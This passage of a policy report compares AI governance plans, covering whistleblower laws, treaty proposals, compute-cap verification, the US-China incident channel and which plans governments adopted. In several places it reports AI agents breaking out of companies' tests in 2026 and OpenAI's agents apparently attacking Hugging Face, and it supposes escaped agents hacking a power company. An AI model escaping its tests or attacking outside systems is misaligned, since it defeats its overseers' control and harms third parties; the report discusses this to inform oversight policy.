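| California's general labour law | Employees | Suspected breaches of law | Government or employer |
| SB 53 | Developers' employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; breaches of SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people in the company |
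| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | Current and former employees and contractors | Weak security; breaches of federal law on AI; failure to respond to a specific danger | Federal authorities, Congress or the company |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors, job applicants and others with a work connection | Breaches of the AI Act, among other laws | The company or authorities; the public in limited cases |
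| UK employment law | Workers | Crimes, breaches of legal duties, dangers to health or safety, and cover-ups | Employer or regulators; others under stricter conditions |

In separate comments on the draft California report, Bullock and Arnold argued that protection should cover risks to public safety even when nobody has broken a law or company policy. SB 53 does this only for catastrophic risks, and only for employees whose work concerns those risks. It might not protect a software engineer who happened to discover a dangerous experiment. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) recommends leaving the list of reportable risks open, protecting anyone with a reasonable belief, and including organisations that evaluate models. Outside testers can see some of the same evidence as employees, but SB 53 does not protect them.

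Suppose an OpenAI safety employee had wanted to warn Australia about the Medicare breach in August, before the company did. SB 53 would probably not have protected the warning, because the breach did not clearly involve a catastrophic risk and an Australian agency is not on the law's list of recipients. The federal bill might treat a slow response as a failure to address a danger, but the employee would still have to report it to American authorities or inside the company.

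#### Retaliation and mistakes

Even a broad whistleblower law offers weak protection if employees cannot prove why they were fired. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior OpenAI safety executive who was fired in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. SB 53 makes such disputes easier for the staff it covers, because once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to the punishment, the company must provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway.

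Financial rewards could offset some of the risk whistleblowers take. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in large cases. But 30% of SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million would be $300,000, less than a sixth of what Kokotajlo stood to lose. A reward scheme would need much larger fines to offset a loss of that size, and the larger rewards might attract weak claims.

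Employees can also be wrong, or reveal trade secrets that help a competitor or spy. Protecting reports to a secure government office, while limiting protection for public disclosures, reduces that danger but leaves employees dependent on the office to act. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections Comments* (2025) therefore recommended that California set out a clear process for receiving reports, so that employees would know the state could use the information they had taken a risk to provide.

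## Treaties, international agencies and verification

Liability and whistleblower laws stop at a country's borders, but a dangerous model built abroad can still harm its people. Governments can respond together in four ways:

- Shared assessment: governments agree on what the risks are, for example by sponsoring the *International AI Safety Report* or the UN's scientific panel.
- Hotlines and notification: governments promise to warn each other about incidents.
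- Common standards: governments or companies promise to follow the same practices, usually without inspection. According to IFP, American and Chinese companies both signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024.
- Binding limits with inspection: states accept a legal cap on what anyone may build, and let outsiders check.

Suppose a Chinese company plans to train a model that can design viruses. Both governments might learn about the risks of such models from a shared assessment. A common standard would require the company to run the same safety tests as an American developer, and a hotline would let Beijing warn Washington if the model escaped. Only a binding limit could stop the training, and it would put foreign inspectors inside a Chinese data centre.

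### From consensus to an international agency

Harris and colleagues feared that AGI could destabilise the world much as nuclear weapons did, with countries racing to build their own systems and risking accidents and war. In their Gladstone plan, American diplomats would first build agreement on the risks. States would then write the plan's safeguards into international law and set up an International AI Agency to monitor compliance.

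The plan puts domestic law before the treaty, so the United States would ask other countries to accept rules it already followed. This order takes time, and the United States still has no regulator of the kind the plan proposed.

ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* (2024) would give international bodies a larger role. It aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, and proposes a treaty with a commission to set rules, a tribunal to settle disputes and a joint laboratory for safety research.

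### A draft treaty to halt development

MIRI has published the text of a possible treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would halt progress towards superintelligence until, among other conditions, alignment researchers had a years-long record of success, which could take decades.

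The draft bans training above 10^24 FLOP. The coalition would have to approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and smaller runs would need no approval. The Gladstone plan's example tiers set their ban ten times higher, at 10^25 FLOP. The draft would have prohibited training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, although people could keep using existing models.

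Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The table shows how long different numbers of chips would take to reach each threshold, assuming each chip runs at 40% of its peak of 10^15 FLOP per second.

| Training run | 16 chips | 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP (monitoring begins) | 18 days | 7 hours | 4 minutes |
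| 10^24 FLOP (ban begins) | 5 years | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 10^26 FLOP (California's threshold) | 495 years | 8 years | 29 days |

Sixteen chips pose little threat today, but better algorithms would change that. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, an ability that takes 10^24 FLOP would take 3.7 × 10^22 three years later, which 16 chips could perform in 67 days. The draft therefore also bans research that advances general AI. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but see no other way to make the cap last.

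They think the research ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments would interview these researchers, encourage whistleblowers and gather intelligence, while inspectors checked that permitted training runs used only approved methods. A small group could still test a new algorithm below the monitoring threshold. It would struggle to learn whether the algorithm worked at scale, but could keep the idea for use after the treaty collapsed.

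Scher and colleagues concede that their plan would give up the American lead and benefits from better AI, and would create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They also designed it for a world where nobody had yet trained a catastrophically dangerous model. Once somebody has, the rules must cover how people run models, which requires more intrusive checks. OpenAI has already placed GPT-6 Astra at its highest level of cyber risk, so a cap on training alone may now be too late to prevent some cyberattacks, though not to prevent superintelligence.

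### Verification before a deal

IFP wants the United States to prepare for an agreement without committing to one. It argues that negotiators can only agree to limits they can check. If inspectors can see that a data centre is running but can't tell what it is being used for, the only enforceable agreement is a crude one that stops harmless work along with dangerous work. Better verification tools would allow a narrower limit, such as one on the riskiest automated AI research.

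IFP estimates that barely 50 people worldwide work on AI verification technology. It proposes that industry and the Commerce Department's testing unit jointly lead an AI Verification Consortium. The consortium would arrange access to hardware, award prizes and build a pilot data centre whose work outsiders could verify. A suitable test cluster might cost tens of millions of dollars.

In the most ambitious competition, each team would get a small cluster and sign mock agreements with the others about how to use it. Teams could win prizes by cheating undetected or by proving that a rival had cheated. This is a better test than a laboratory demonstration, because a government under a real treaty would also look for ways to evade the verification equipment.

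Preparation is also politically risky, because funding verification may raise expectations of a treaty the government doesn't want. But if the government waits until it wants a treaty, it may find that nobody can enforce one.

### Britain's proposed convention

When the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its report in November 2026, it also asked for evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention on AI safety and security in 2027. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, that year. The committee has not yet decided what the convention should contain, so it could be anything from a shared set of principles to a treaty with inspectors.

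The G20 includes both the United States and China, but it works by consensus and its declarations are not binding. The day after the committee reported, President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Other countries could sign a convention on frontier AI without the United States, as they did with the 1997 treaty banning landmines. But the US absence would weaken an AI convention much more, because most of the leading developers are American.

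### What the United States and China have agreed

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the talks. Within a week, after a summit in Washington, both governments announced a communication channel for incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that China's uses "AI" where the American one uses "super intelligence".

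Bessent said in November that he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Such exchanges would move the dialogue from notification towards common standards. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Bessent planned to advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, where Trump and President Xi Jinping met on 19 November. It is unclear whether officials held the separate round of talks due that month.

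In an interview quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. This was the only new result he reported from Shenzhen, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentions it.

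Bessent described the agreement in two different ways. He said people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". A ship's defence system that shoots down incoming missiles without waiting for an officer would violate the first version but probably not the second. Neither version covers the training or testing of civilian models, where the 2026 breakouts happened.

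#### How useful is the incident channel?

Suppose AI agents escape from an American company's test and hack a Chinese power company. Chinese officials see an attack from American servers and may suspect the US government. A prompt call explaining the accident could prevent retaliation if the officials believe it, but they might not, because a government that had ordered the attack would have reason to give the same explanation.

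The US government can also share only what it knows. Until OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, the government would have had nothing to report over a hotline. A hotline would work better if each country first required its developers to report incidents quickly.

Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public account of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Political disputes could also shut the channel down. UA.News' *US and China agree 2027 maritime working group agenda* reports that US-China talks on avoiding accidents at sea, held under a 1998 agreement, stopped in August 2022 after the Speaker of the US House visited Taiwan and resumed only in April 2024.

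### How states could check each other

A limit on AI training requires much more verification than a hotline between governments does. Each country has to declare its chips, and inspectors have to count them, confirm what they are running and look for undeclared sites.

#### Declaring the chips

Companies know which chips they own, so governments could collect declarations now with ordinary paperwork. The obstacles are legal and political. The United States has no general registry of advanced chips, and a complete Chinese declaration would include smuggled ones. China might need a US promise not to use the list to punish the smugglers or their suppliers. Both countries would also have to decide whether to declare military computers.

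#### Counting them

Inspectors can already visit a data centre and compare the chips' serial numbers with the manufacturers' records. They need to check only a random sample. If 1,000 of a site's 100,000 declared chips are missing, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99^300).

A strict compute cap requires much more careful chip counting than a loose one. The 1,000 missing chips could exceed MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP in 29 days, but would need eight years to reach 10^26 FLOP. Researchers are still working on ways to count chips remotely, such as tamper-resistant location checks.

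#### Confirming what they run

This step is the least developed. Inspectors could be stationed in the building, and Scher and colleagues would begin that way, but watching the racks doesn't show what the chips are calculating. IFP describes four technologies that might, none of them mature:

- Power meters could help to tell training from answering users' questions, but reinforcement learning combines the two, since the model generates answers and then learns from them.
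- Secure components in the chips would confirm facts about their use without revealing the data. Nvidia already sells chips with a related security feature, though a treaty would need a stronger version.
- Automatic spot checks would run a small share of the declared jobs again and compare the results. An operator could leave a forbidden job off the list, so inspectors would also need proof that the listed jobs account for all the chips' time.
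- A trusted AI system would examine the operator's secrets, report only whether it had found a breach, and then erase its memory. Both governments would have to be sure that the other had not tampered with it.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that it may be very difficult to build checks that withstand highly capable AI. For example, a country could use its best model to search for flaws in the meters. The checks would then be weakest against the developers a treaty most needs to restrain.

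#### Finding undeclared sites

Intelligence agencies can find very large data centres. An H100 chip draws about 700 watts, or roughly twice that including the rest of its server and cooling, so 100,000 of them need around 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. A thousand need about 1.4 megawatts, which is ordinary for a factory. Satellites and electricity records could therefore help enforce a limit near the frontier, but not one at 10^24 FLOP, which takes far fewer chips.

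*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and colleagues, recommends tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres. Investigators would subtract the chips inspectors had found from the total the factories had made. This works well for new chips, which come from a few factories, but less well for the millions already sold. If the world had 10 million H100-equivalents and investigators could not account for 1%, the missing 100,000 could perform a 10^26 FLOP run in a month. The paper also recommends using whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspicious sites.

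### Why would China join?

A halt without China would not last. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. But Chinese leaders could reasonably suspect that a limit on AI was another way to keep them behind, because the United States denies China the best American chips.

#### Mutual fear of losing control

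Neither the United States nor China benefits if an AI system escapes everyone's control. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that they should work together to keep AI under human control, according to a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). IFP says that dangerous AI abilities will eventually spread, so Chinese companies may face the same risks as American ones.

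Fear of catastrophe alone may not sustain a deal, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose each country values winning a race to superintelligence at 100, losing it at −100, and a catastrophe at −1,000. Any attempt to build it has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe for both countries. If both race, each has an even chance of winning.

| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
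| Both halt | No race | 0 |
| Both race | 0.95 × 0 − 0.05 × 1,000 | −50 |
| It cheats while the other halts | 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 | 45 |
| It halts while the other cheats | 0.95 × (−100) − 0.05 × 1,000 | −145 |

Both countries prefer a mutual halt to a race, but each would gain by cheating and fears that the other will cheat. If the race resumes whenever inspectors catch a cheat, a country does better by complying once the chance of detection exceeds 45/95, or 47%. Imperfect inspection can therefore deter cheating, although a country that risks a loss of 145 may demand a higher chance of detection.

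If leaders put the chance of catastrophe at 10% instead of 5%, even successful cheating is worth −10, and the halt needs little inspection. The result depends heavily on how dangerous leaders think the technology is. Scher and colleagues judged in mid-2025 that neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt. Leaders who expect AI to be decisive but controllable have more reason to race. After the September summit, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

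#### Access in exchange for inspection

Another possible bargain would offer China something it wants. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, proposes giving technical support to countries that accept an international agency's oversight, and using export controls to restrict advanced hardware for those that refuse. MIRI's draft similarly lets only members own or operate large numbers of AI chips. China would gain chips it cannot buy now, and the United States would learn how China used them.

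American officials could object that China can expel inspectors. If China had 100,000 chips at a monitored site and threw the inspectors out, it could finish a 10^26 FLOP run 29 days later. Scher and colleagues accept this weakness because destroying the chips would also end their safe uses. Keeping the chips in a third country would give other governments more time to respond, but would make the chips less attractive to China.

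The offer may also be losing value, because China has already held back licensed H200s to build up its own industry. In any case, the two governments can't make this trade in talks that leave out export controls. Trump said in September that he was "not looking to open it up" while the United States leads.

#### Pressure

IFP argues that a longer American lead would give Washington more leverage. Scher and colleagues would use export controls and sanctions against countries outside their coalition, and would allow stronger action to disrupt a project nearing superintelligence. If the United States and China applied this pressure together, few other countries could resist it for long.

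It is less convincing as a way to recruit China itself. Inspectors need the host country's cooperation, and a government that signs under duress has a strong reason to withhold it. Restrictions also push China to make its own chips, for which foreign manufacturers have no sales records. However, Xi still called for cooperation on AI risk after the United States tightened its controls on rented computing power three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Pressure did not end the talks, but it has not yet produced a written commitment beyond the September announcement.

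A lead also affects where each side would want to set the limit. A cap above the current frontier would let China catch up to the same ceiling, while a cap below the frontier would immediately erase part of the American lead. The country that is ahead has the most to lose from either cap, so the lead that IFP wants as leverage could make Washington less willing to use it that way.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

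Nuclear arms control shows that rivals can limit a dangerous technology without trusting each other. It also supports IFP's case for early research. The US defence research agency began Project Vela, a programme to detect nuclear explosions, in 1959. Four years later, the Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests, largely because the two sides could not agree on how to verify a ban on them.

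Governments also divided nuclear arms control among separate agencies and treaties, which they set up over decades. They created the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, more than a decade before the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. The main treaties cutting American and Soviet long-range weapons came later still. AI negotiators could likewise begin with a technical agency or an incident agreement and postpone a training cap until they could enforce it.

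AI chips, like nuclear material, are scarce and come from a small number of facilities. But inspectors can measure the physical difference between uranium enriched for a bomb and reactor fuel, whereas a chip that has trained a forbidden model looks the same as one used for harmless work. The computing power needed to train a model of a given capability also falls threefold each year, unlike the amount of uranium needed for a bomb, and a trained model can be copied onto a portable drive.

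Nuclear treaties have also failed in ways that might be unacceptable for superintelligence. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties and probably limited the number of nuclear states, but India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without joining it, and North Korea withdrew and built them too. The world has so far survived these failures because other countries could deter the new nuclear powers. A treaty on superintelligence would have to prevent every failure if Scher and colleagues are right that a single uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone. If they are wrong, a treaty that strict would impose decades of surveillance and lost research for a danger that weaker measures could have managed.

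## How the plans differ, and what governments adopted

The five main plans all call for outsiders to test frontier models, but only the Gladstone plan and the UK committee report would let a government block a release. The table compares the plans measure by measure. "Binding" means the measure would place a legal duty on companies or states, or give officials a power over them. "Voluntary" means the plan recommends the measure without such a duty. It also covers anything a government would do with its own staff and money. "Absent" means the measure isn't among the plan's main recommendations.

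| Measure | Gladstone plan (2024) | California report (2025) | 2025 White House plan | IFP report (2026) | UK committee report (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on training or computing power | Binding | Absent | Absent | Voluntary | Absent |
| Disclosure of safety practices | Binding | Binding | Absent | Binding | Binding |
| Outside testing or audits | Binding | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Binding |
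| Approval or veto before release | Binding | Absent | Absent | Absent | Binding |
| Legal ceiling on training | Binding | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Export controls on chips | Binding | Absent | Binding | Binding | Absent |
| Incident reporting | Absent | Binding | Voluntary | Binding | Binding |
| Response plans and warning signs | Voluntary | Absent | Voluntary | Voluntary | Absent |
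| Public money for safety research or testing | Voluntary | Absent | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Power to order a halt | Binding | Absent | Absent | Absent | Binding |
| Liability for developers | Binding | Absent | Absent | Absent | Binding |
| Whistleblower protection | Absent | Binding | Absent | Binding | Binding |
| International rules on AI safety | Binding | Absent | Absent | Voluntary | Binding |
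| Research on verifying agreements | Absent | Absent | Absent | Voluntary | Absent |

No measure is binding in all five plans. Disclosure of safety practices comes closest, since only the White House plan omits it. Four plans include incident reporting, and four propose public funding for safety research or testing. Only the Gladstone plan contains a ceiling on training, and only IFP makes verification research a main recommendation.

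Some cells are matters of judgement. The California report endorses no bill, so "binding" there means that legislators would need to pass a statute to carry out the principle. The Gladstone plan's first two cells follow from its licensing system, which could hardly work unless developers told the regulator what they were doing. The British cell on international rules is right only if the proposed convention would bind the states that joined it, which the committee has not settled. The number of cells a plan fills is also a poor measure of its strictness, because one ban on training would affect a company more than several duties to publish documents.

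### Why the plans differ

#### The threat

The White House, in its 2025 plan, and IFP, in its report, are both suspicious of regulation and want to keep the American lead, but they focus on different dangers. The White House plan is mainly about foreign rivals. IFP is concerned with automated AI research, which it thinks could produce dangerous abilities faster than anyone can build defences, or systems that escape control. IFP also warns that power could become concentrated, because a company whose internal models were far ahead of everyone else's could gain great economic power, or an advantage in hacking and persuasion.

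Both plans would tighten chip controls by law, which makes sense under either account of the danger. They differ on measures aimed at American companies. IFP would have Congress require companies to report incidents and disclose how they manage risk. It would also use the dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI ability. A government worried only about China would have little reason to do either. IAPS's *The Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* notes that the White House plan includes national security tests of frontier models and planning for AI incidents, but the plan imposes no duties on developers.

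Part of the difference may come from timing rather than the threat. IFP published its report thirteen months later, after the attack on Hugging Face, and the White House might have written a different plan by then.

#### The client

The State Department commissioned the Gladstone plan, and the governor of California commissioned the California report. California cannot sign treaties or run national export controls, which explains two of the absences in the report's column.

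The commissioning body's powers explain less of the remaining differences between the plans. Harris and colleagues proposed a domestic regulator in the Gladstone plan, although the State Department bureau that paid for it does not license technology companies. The California working group left out liability, which the state's legislature has the power to change. The governor's politics may better explain that omission. Newsom had just vetoed a bill that would have put safety duties on developers, and Bommasani and colleagues say he asked for help supporting the use of generative AI as well as governing it.

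#### The date

California also allows a comparison over time, because Governor Newsom sought advice twice. In June 2025 the working group recommended a system for reporting harm after a model's release. AI agents later broke out of several companies' tests, and in November 2026 a smaller panel advised Newsom to require faster and broader reporting than the state already did.

Those events probably explain part of the change, but the panel also had different members and an easier task, because it could point to particular clauses of an existing law. The working group had to set out principles before the state had one.

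#### Trust in government

The IFP report and the UK committee report both appeared in the second half of 2026 and address what companies do with models before release. The committee wants a new regulator that can stop that work. IFP's conditions for any measure include that it not create a regulatory apparatus that people are likely to misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies.

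IFP argues that only elected leaders have the legitimacy to coordinate a large shift of resources towards safety, and that the US government lacks the institutions to follow technical progress or respond to it. It would therefore build up the Commerce Department's testing unit first. Britain already has an institute that employs more than 100 technical specialists, according to *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament by the minister for AI (Narayan, 2026).

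The two sides may therefore disagree partly because they have different governments in mind. If the American unit grew to the size IFP recommends, the objection that officials lack expertise would weaken, but the objection about misuse would remain, because a president can misuse a competent regulator too.

### Sequence, combination and low regret

The plans also combine measures differently. Harris and colleagues put theirs in sequence, starting with interim controls and ending with a treaty. They also wanted a wide margin of safety, with overlapping controls so that the failure of one would not be disastrous.

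The British committee would combine five approaches:

- targeted laws against known risks;
- a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm;
- digital rights, with remedies for people whose rights are breached;
- criminal penalties for misusing models to cause harm;
- international cooperation and a convention on AI safety.

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argues that each approach has limits on its own. A criminal law can punish a hacker who misuses a model, but it may not apply when an agent escapes without anyone intending it. A duty on developers covers the escape, but Parliament would struggle to enforce it against a company in China. A convention might help with that.

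The committee sets a timetable but does not rank the five approaches. According to the Society for Computers & Law, it wants a bill in the next parliamentary session and objectives for Britain's G20 presidency published within three months, or by 18 February 2027. Diplomacy would therefore begin before the bill became law, whereas the Gladstone plan puts a treaty after domestic rules. The committee insists that negotiations must not delay safeguards at home.

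IFP instead applies five tests to each measure. A measure should:

- target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible;
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research never becomes dangerous;
- avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage;
- avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that people are likely to misuse.

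Whistleblower protection passes these tests fairly easily. A licence for training would have difficulty meeting the third, because developers would have lost time for nothing if the danger proved small, and the fifth, because officials could refuse a licence to a company they disliked. Some of IFP's own proposals also fit the tests poorly. Export controls, for example, do not target only dangerous development, because a chip that the United States refuses to sell to China might have gone to a weather service.

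The tests favour measures that people won't regret if the danger turns out to be small, so they could exclude a measure that is essential only if the danger is large. To address this, IFP proposes agreeing on thresholds and responses in advance and holding back the burdensome measures until a threshold is crossed.

The choice between that approach and the Gladstone plan depends largely on how much warning a government will get. Suppose Congress needs two years to create a regulator. If clear signs of danger appear three years ahead, Congress can wait for them and still act in time, sparing companies years of unnecessary limits. If the signs appear only one year ahead, the regulator will arrive a year late, which is what Harris and colleagues feared.

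### Systematic comparisons

The largest collection of proposals comes from the White House's request for public comments on its 2025 plan, which drew 10,068 submissions. IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) used AI to sort them and found that about 93% came from individuals, and that around 95% of those concerned copyright. It then focused on 721 submissions from organisations and extracted 4,784 recommendations.

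| Topic | Recommendations | Share of all 4,784 |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 1,129 | 24% |
| Security | 721 | 15% |
| Talent and education | 662 | 14% |
| Evidence of risks | 605 | 13% |
| Export controls | 194 | 4% |
| Open-source AI | 156 | 3% |

A recommendation could fall under several topics, so some of these groups overlap. The recommendations on evidence of risk included required testing, incident reporting and government plans for responding to different future findings. Most recommendations on export controls favoured stronger or more effective controls. Frontier developers concentrated on infrastructure, deregulation and global engagement, and tended not to address evidence of risk. IFP itself campaigns on AI policy, and its summary gives no error rate for the AI that extracted the recommendations.

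IAPP's *AI in every home*, an analysis by a professional association for privacy specialists, compared the comments with the finished plan. It counted 755 organisations, slightly more than IFP did. The plan adopted common requests for AI education, energy and data centres, and cooperation between government and industry. It left out other common requests for guidance on copyright, a federal privacy law, and safeguards for high-risk uses of AI. The White House also gave chip controls more weight than the commenters had.

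On liability, the plan went in the opposite direction from the Gladstone plan and the British committee. It called for a review of earlier Federal Trade Commission investigations to make sure they did not advance theories of liability that "unduly burden AI innovation".

A match between a comment and the final text does not prove that the comment had any effect. For example, the plan recommended that agencies consider a state's AI rules when deciding on funding. *Trump's Plan for AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that this resembles both what several large companies had asked for and a moratorium on state AI laws that had already failed in Congress. The administration could have taken the idea from either.

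The idea of chip location checks is easier to trace. A researcher at IAPS claims to have co-written the first full report on it in 2024, and the White House plan recommended exploring it the following year. The think tank may have helped spread the idea, but the White House did not require the checks.

#### Who supplies evidence

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 substantial comments submitted to 40 American AI consultations, using a language model to extract the sources they cited. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses.

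The result weakens the argument that companies capture regulators by overwhelming officials with technical evidence. It does not rule out capture by other means, such as lobbying officials or testifying to Congress. Tran and colleagues measured what officials received, not what they used. They cite a study by Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, which found that in roughly two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it made no change to the binding text.

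Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, looked for signs that governments had used public comments. They compared consultations in Australia (510 submissions), the United States (326, on open-weight models) and Colombia (73), and concluded that none of the three governments had responded adequately to the comments.

#### Surveys and databases

In 2023 GovAI asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society what leading AI developers should do. Of the 51 who replied, 98% agreed that developers should assess a model's risks before release and allow third-party audits. The questions were about company practice, so someone who agreed with audits might still oppose a law requiring them.

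Researchers are also building tools to compare laws and proposals in bulk. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) measures how much of each document concerns each of ten topics. It treats parts of the White House plan as separate documents, so it can show where a long plan changes subject. But a passage proposing a licence and one rejecting it might cover the same topic, so a reader still has to check which side each takes.

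A more detailed method is to record each legal provision separately. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes who must test a model and whether the tester is independent of the developer. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) separates laws that allow intervention from cases where a regulator has suspended or restricted a system. This distinction matters for judging adoption because a government can create a legal power and never use it.

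### What became of the plans

When a government adopts a measure after a plan recommends it, the plan may not have caused the decision. The evidence that it did is stronger if officials credit the plan, if the measure was not already under way, and if governments without a similar plan did something different.

#### The National Security Commission on AI

The commission's *Final Report* of March 2021 recommended that the United States and its allies restrict exports of advanced chip-making equipment. The United States imposed controls in 2022, and the Netherlands widened its own in 2023. The first Dutch restrictions dated from 2019, before the report.

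The commission also supported federal money for chip factories. Congress authorised such support in January 2021, two months before the *Final Report*, and funded it in 2022. The commission may deserve some credit, because it had sent legislators interim recommendations, but a chip shortage and competition with China also gave them reasons to act.

Another recommendation, a national computing resource for researchers, led to a pilot programme in 2024. In 2025, organisations were still asking the White House to establish and fund the full version, according to IFP's analysis of the comments.

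#### The Gladstone plan

Some policies that resemble the Gladstone plan came before it. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, issued four months before Gladstone delivered its plan, required developers to report to the government. Companies then told the Commerce Department about their safety tests, large computing clusters and plans to train powerful models, according to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024).

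The government also held its first exercise on AI incidents in June 2024 and introduced controls on some model weights in January 2025, but later abandoned the controls. The Gladstone plan had recommended preparedness and supply-chain controls, but the State Department called Gladstone's work one of many sources, and agencies had their own reasons for both steps.

Congress has not created the regulator, the licences or the treaty agency that Harris and colleagues proposed. The clearest link to later policy is Mark Beall, who co-wrote the plan and publicly supported the AI Kill Switch Act in 2026. That bill contains a version of the plan's emergency powers. Beall's support shows that the idea was still being discussed, but not that the bill's sponsors took it from the plan.

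#### The California report

The best evidence that a commissioned plan changed a law comes from California. State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 53 already included whistleblower protection before the working group published its draft in March 2025. In July, three weeks after the final report, Wiener added requirements to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, and credited the working group's recommendations. Newsom signed the bill that September.

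The report therefore probably helped bring about the disclosure and reporting duties, but it cannot have been the source of the whistleblower clause. SB 53 does not include the legal protection for outside evaluators that Bommasani and colleagues recommended.

The California report's effect is harder to judge because New York passed a law without commissioning a plan of its own. Legislators in New York and Illinois were already considering safety disclosures and annual audits while the California group was writing. California might also have passed a law without the report, though perhaps later or with different duties. New York's law requires reports on much the same events as California's, so the California report may have influenced it indirectly.

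#### The UK committee report

The British government had not formally replied to the committee by 4 December 2026, and by convention has until 18 January 2027. Even a favourable reply would not guarantee a law. In its January 2025 reply to an earlier Commons committee, the government agreed that Britain needed legislation specific to AI, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). It promised to consult soon on binding rules for the most powerful models and on giving the AI Security Institute a statutory basis.

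That December, the LabourList opinion article *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) criticised the government for still not having introduced a bill. Nearly two years after the promise, the new committee found that Britain still lacked a legislative framework for frontier AI.

Ministers took some steps while the new inquiry was under way. In a letter to its chair on 23 September 2026, Narayan (2026) committed the government only to keeping all potential interventions "under consideration". On 12 October he announced a specialist team for major incidents involving AI agents and said the government was considering how a pending cybersecurity bill could better protect essential services. The committee published its report five weeks later, so the report cannot have caused these decisions, although the committee's hearings may have added pressure.

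Prime Minister Burnham went further on 30 November, when he created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety through the G20, according to 10 Downing Street. His proposals for independent checks and quick incident reporting overlap with the committee's, but he did not announce a regulator with the power to stop a model.

Burnham changed his mind just after a cyberattack disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions. He said the attackers had used AI tools, the Associated Press reported. The AI Security Institute had also warned him in a letter about the growing risks. A commentator quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* attributes his change of mind to the attack and the letter. This is a more obvious explanation than persuasion by MPs, which the timing might suggest.

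### Do commissioned plans matter?

The argument for such plans is that officials have little time to design policy after a shock. Two bills containing emergency powers reached the US House on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI told the public that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. The bills' sponsors had presumably drafted much of the text beforehand. A plan can give officials such text, or at least a list of options, in advance.

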